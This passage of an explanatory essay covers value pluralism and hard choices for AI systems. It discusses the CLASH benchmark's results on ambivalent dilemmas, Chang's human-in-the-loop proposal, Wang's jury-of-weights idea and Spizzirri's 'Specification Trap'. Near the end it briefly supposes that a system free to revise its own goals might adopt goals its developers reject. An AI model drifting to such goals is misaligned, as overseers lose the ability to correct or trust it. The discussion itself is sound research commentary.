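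*CLASH* allowed models to answer that a case was ambiguous. Lee and colleagues collected 345 dilemmas with serious consequences, such as a doctor choosing which patient should receive a kidney when one of them is a close friend. For each dilemma, GPT-4o wrote 11 descriptions of a character's values, which people checked and revised. In one of the 11, the character endorses both sides equally, so when a model is asked whether that character would find an action acceptable, the correct answer is "Ambiguous".

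| Model | Both sides equal | One side has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | 62.90% | 85.22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.01% | 95.22% |
| GPT-5 | 24.06% | 95.36% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 12.46% | 96.96% |

On the cases where values conflict most, random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. GPT-5 and DeepSeek did worse because they usually gave a definite answer. DeepSeek still scored 84.54% overall, so its failure on these cases isn't visible in the average. In one case, a bank employee could take money from a customer's account without permission to save a colleague's job. Qwen3-32B reasoned that the character might see this as a necessary evil, but then answered no.

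For comparison, two people who did not know the purpose of the research answered questions about 50 of the situations and were right 92.8% of the time across all question types. This figure doesn't show how well people do on the ambivalent cases alone. Developers have also released newer models since the test.

The low scores don't necessarily mean that the models can't understand ambivalence. Lee and colleagues also described characters who started by favouring one side and came to endorse both equally. "Ambiguous" was again the correct answer about the characters' current view, and GPT-5 gave it 59.86% of the time, more than twice as often as for characters who had been ambivalent from the start. Perhaps describing the change made the balance easier to notice, but Claude Sonnet 4 barely improved, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.

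The test also can't identify parity, because "Ambiguous" would be a natural answer whether the options were equally good, on a par or incomparable. Researchers could separate equality from the other two by slightly improving one option, for example by adding that one kidney patient would probably live a few weeks longer, and asking again. A character that had thought the options exactly equal should now prefer the improved one, so a second "Ambiguous" would rule out equality.

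### Machines that refer hard choices to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise options that are on a par. She thinks that, as far as the relation between the options is concerned, a machine may toss a coin when it faces uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness. When the options are on a par, it should never toss a coin, but should stop and wait for a person.

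Chang wants a person involved because she thinks that when the reasons we find in the world don't settle a question, we can create a new reason by committing ourselves to an option, which a coin flip can't do for us. The lawyer who might have been a clarinettist commits herself to the law, and this gives her a reason not to change careers the next day.

The proposal suits advice about personal decisions. If a user is choosing between a permanent job and a post at a start-up, and the model rates the two as on a par, it can explain what each offers and leave the choice to her, since she will live with the commitment.

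Handing hard choices to people is more difficult when a system acts without supervision. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, notes that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be dangerous. He also thinks it is fine to choose at random between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. Ordinary computer programs have made decisions for people for decades without recognising hard choices, so he asks Chang to explain why newer systems must recognise them.

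One alternative is to have people choose a rule instead of deciding each case. Wang describes how Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of liver transplant policies. They measured deaths, differences in access between regions and the distance organs travelled, and excluded policies that did worse than another on every measure. People responsible for policy could then choose among the rest, and the chosen rule would rank patients automatically. The choice would still be hard, but they could make it without the time pressure of a transplant decision.

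Wang agrees with Chang that systems designed to optimise can't identify hard choices. A system that maximises a weighted sum always ranks one option above the other or scores them equally. A system that only removes options worse in every respect leaves the rest unranked, even when some are obviously better than others. It would keep both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake as possible choices, since the cake is better in one respect.

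His argument doesn't apply directly to language models, which he thinks imitate a decision-maker by predicting text. They can describe a choice as hard if asked. But he points out that developers combine several goals into a single reward when they train a model. Kaleido's formula and Yao and colleagues' distance also fit his description of an optimiser, because they turn several scores into one number.

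Wang suggests a solution based on a theory by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a divided jury. In place of jurors, the system would contain several sets of weights, each a reasonable way to balance the values. It would prefer one option to another only if that option scored higher under every set. Here is how answers would compare with the kind but dishonest one, (0, 1), under two such sets.

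| Answer (honesty, kindness) | Juror A: weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Juror B: weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Compared with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.60 | |
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 | Jurors disagree |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.64 | 0.46 | Jurors disagree |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.70 | Both prefer the honest answer |

The jurors still disagree after a small improvement to one answer but not after a large one, as expected if the answers are on a par. A simpler system that flagged any two answers whose totals differ by less than some margin would also flag (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), although the second is plainly better. Wang's method avoids this mistake because both jurors prefer the second.

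The jury doesn't settle the philosophical dispute. Broome could treat each set of weights as one way to make the word "better" precise, and the arithmetic would be the same. Someone also has to choose the jurors, and if the weights may range from 0.4 to 0.6, it is fair to ask why 0.39 is unreasonable. With many values and a wide range of weights, the jurors would disagree about nearly everything. Wang has not built the system and presents it as an idea for engineers to explore.

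A system that recognises a hard choice may still be unable to resolve it. Wang thinks that people resolve hard choices by reconsidering what they want, and that no current system can revise its own goals as freely. Giving a system that freedom could make it unsafe, because it might adopt goals its developers would reject. He leaves open whether the benefit would justify the risk.

### The argument of *The Specification Trap*

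A more sweeping objection to fixed values comes from Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*. He argues that no fixed statement of human values, whether a set of weights or a written list of principles, is enough to keep a highly capable system aligned. His argument combines three difficulties:

- Data about what people choose can't establish what they ought to choose.
- Human values are plural and often incommensurable, as Isaiah Berlin held.
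- The meaning of a value changes as AI systems change the world. For example, a user may agree to something only because a system has cultivated her trust, and a rule written earlier may not say whether this counts as consent.

Spizzirri thinks that keeping several goals separate, the usual way to respect pluralism, makes another problem worse. A developer would then need to know how important each goal is, and data about choices can't establish this.

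He also doubts that leaving scores uncombined avoids the problem of pluralism. The system still has to choose one action, whether by applying hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person. He thinks hidden weights bring back the common measure, an arbitrary choice gives up the claim to be aligned, and asking a person every time is impractical. Written principles don't help, because an instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle what to do when the two conflict.

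Options that lack a common measure can still be compared, as in the case of justice and mercy, and ranking them from best to worst doesn't require units. Spizzirri writes that pluralism denies that a complete ordering of outcomes exists, but the lack of a common measure isn't enough to show this. He needs the stronger claim that, for some pairs of options, neither is better and the two are not equal, which the small-improvement argument tries to establish.

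An arbitrary choice also need not be a failure of alignment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Amartya Sen the view that a choice is justified as long as no available option is better. If two answers are on a par, a model can justifiably give either one. But a series of such choices can leave a system with a worse answer than it started with. It could move from (1, 0.1) to (0, 1) and then to (1, 0), because neither option is better at each step, yet (1, 0) is worse than (1, 0.1). A developer could prevent this by having the system record the options it has given up and reject anything worse than one of them.

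Spizzirri thinks fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision, and he accepts that he has not proved that every fixed method must fail. He thinks the danger begins when people stop revising the specification. Regular revision makes sense because what consent or transparency means can change. But it doesn't provide a common measure for honesty and kindness, so a system with updated values still has to decide what to say to the friend who gave the dull speech.
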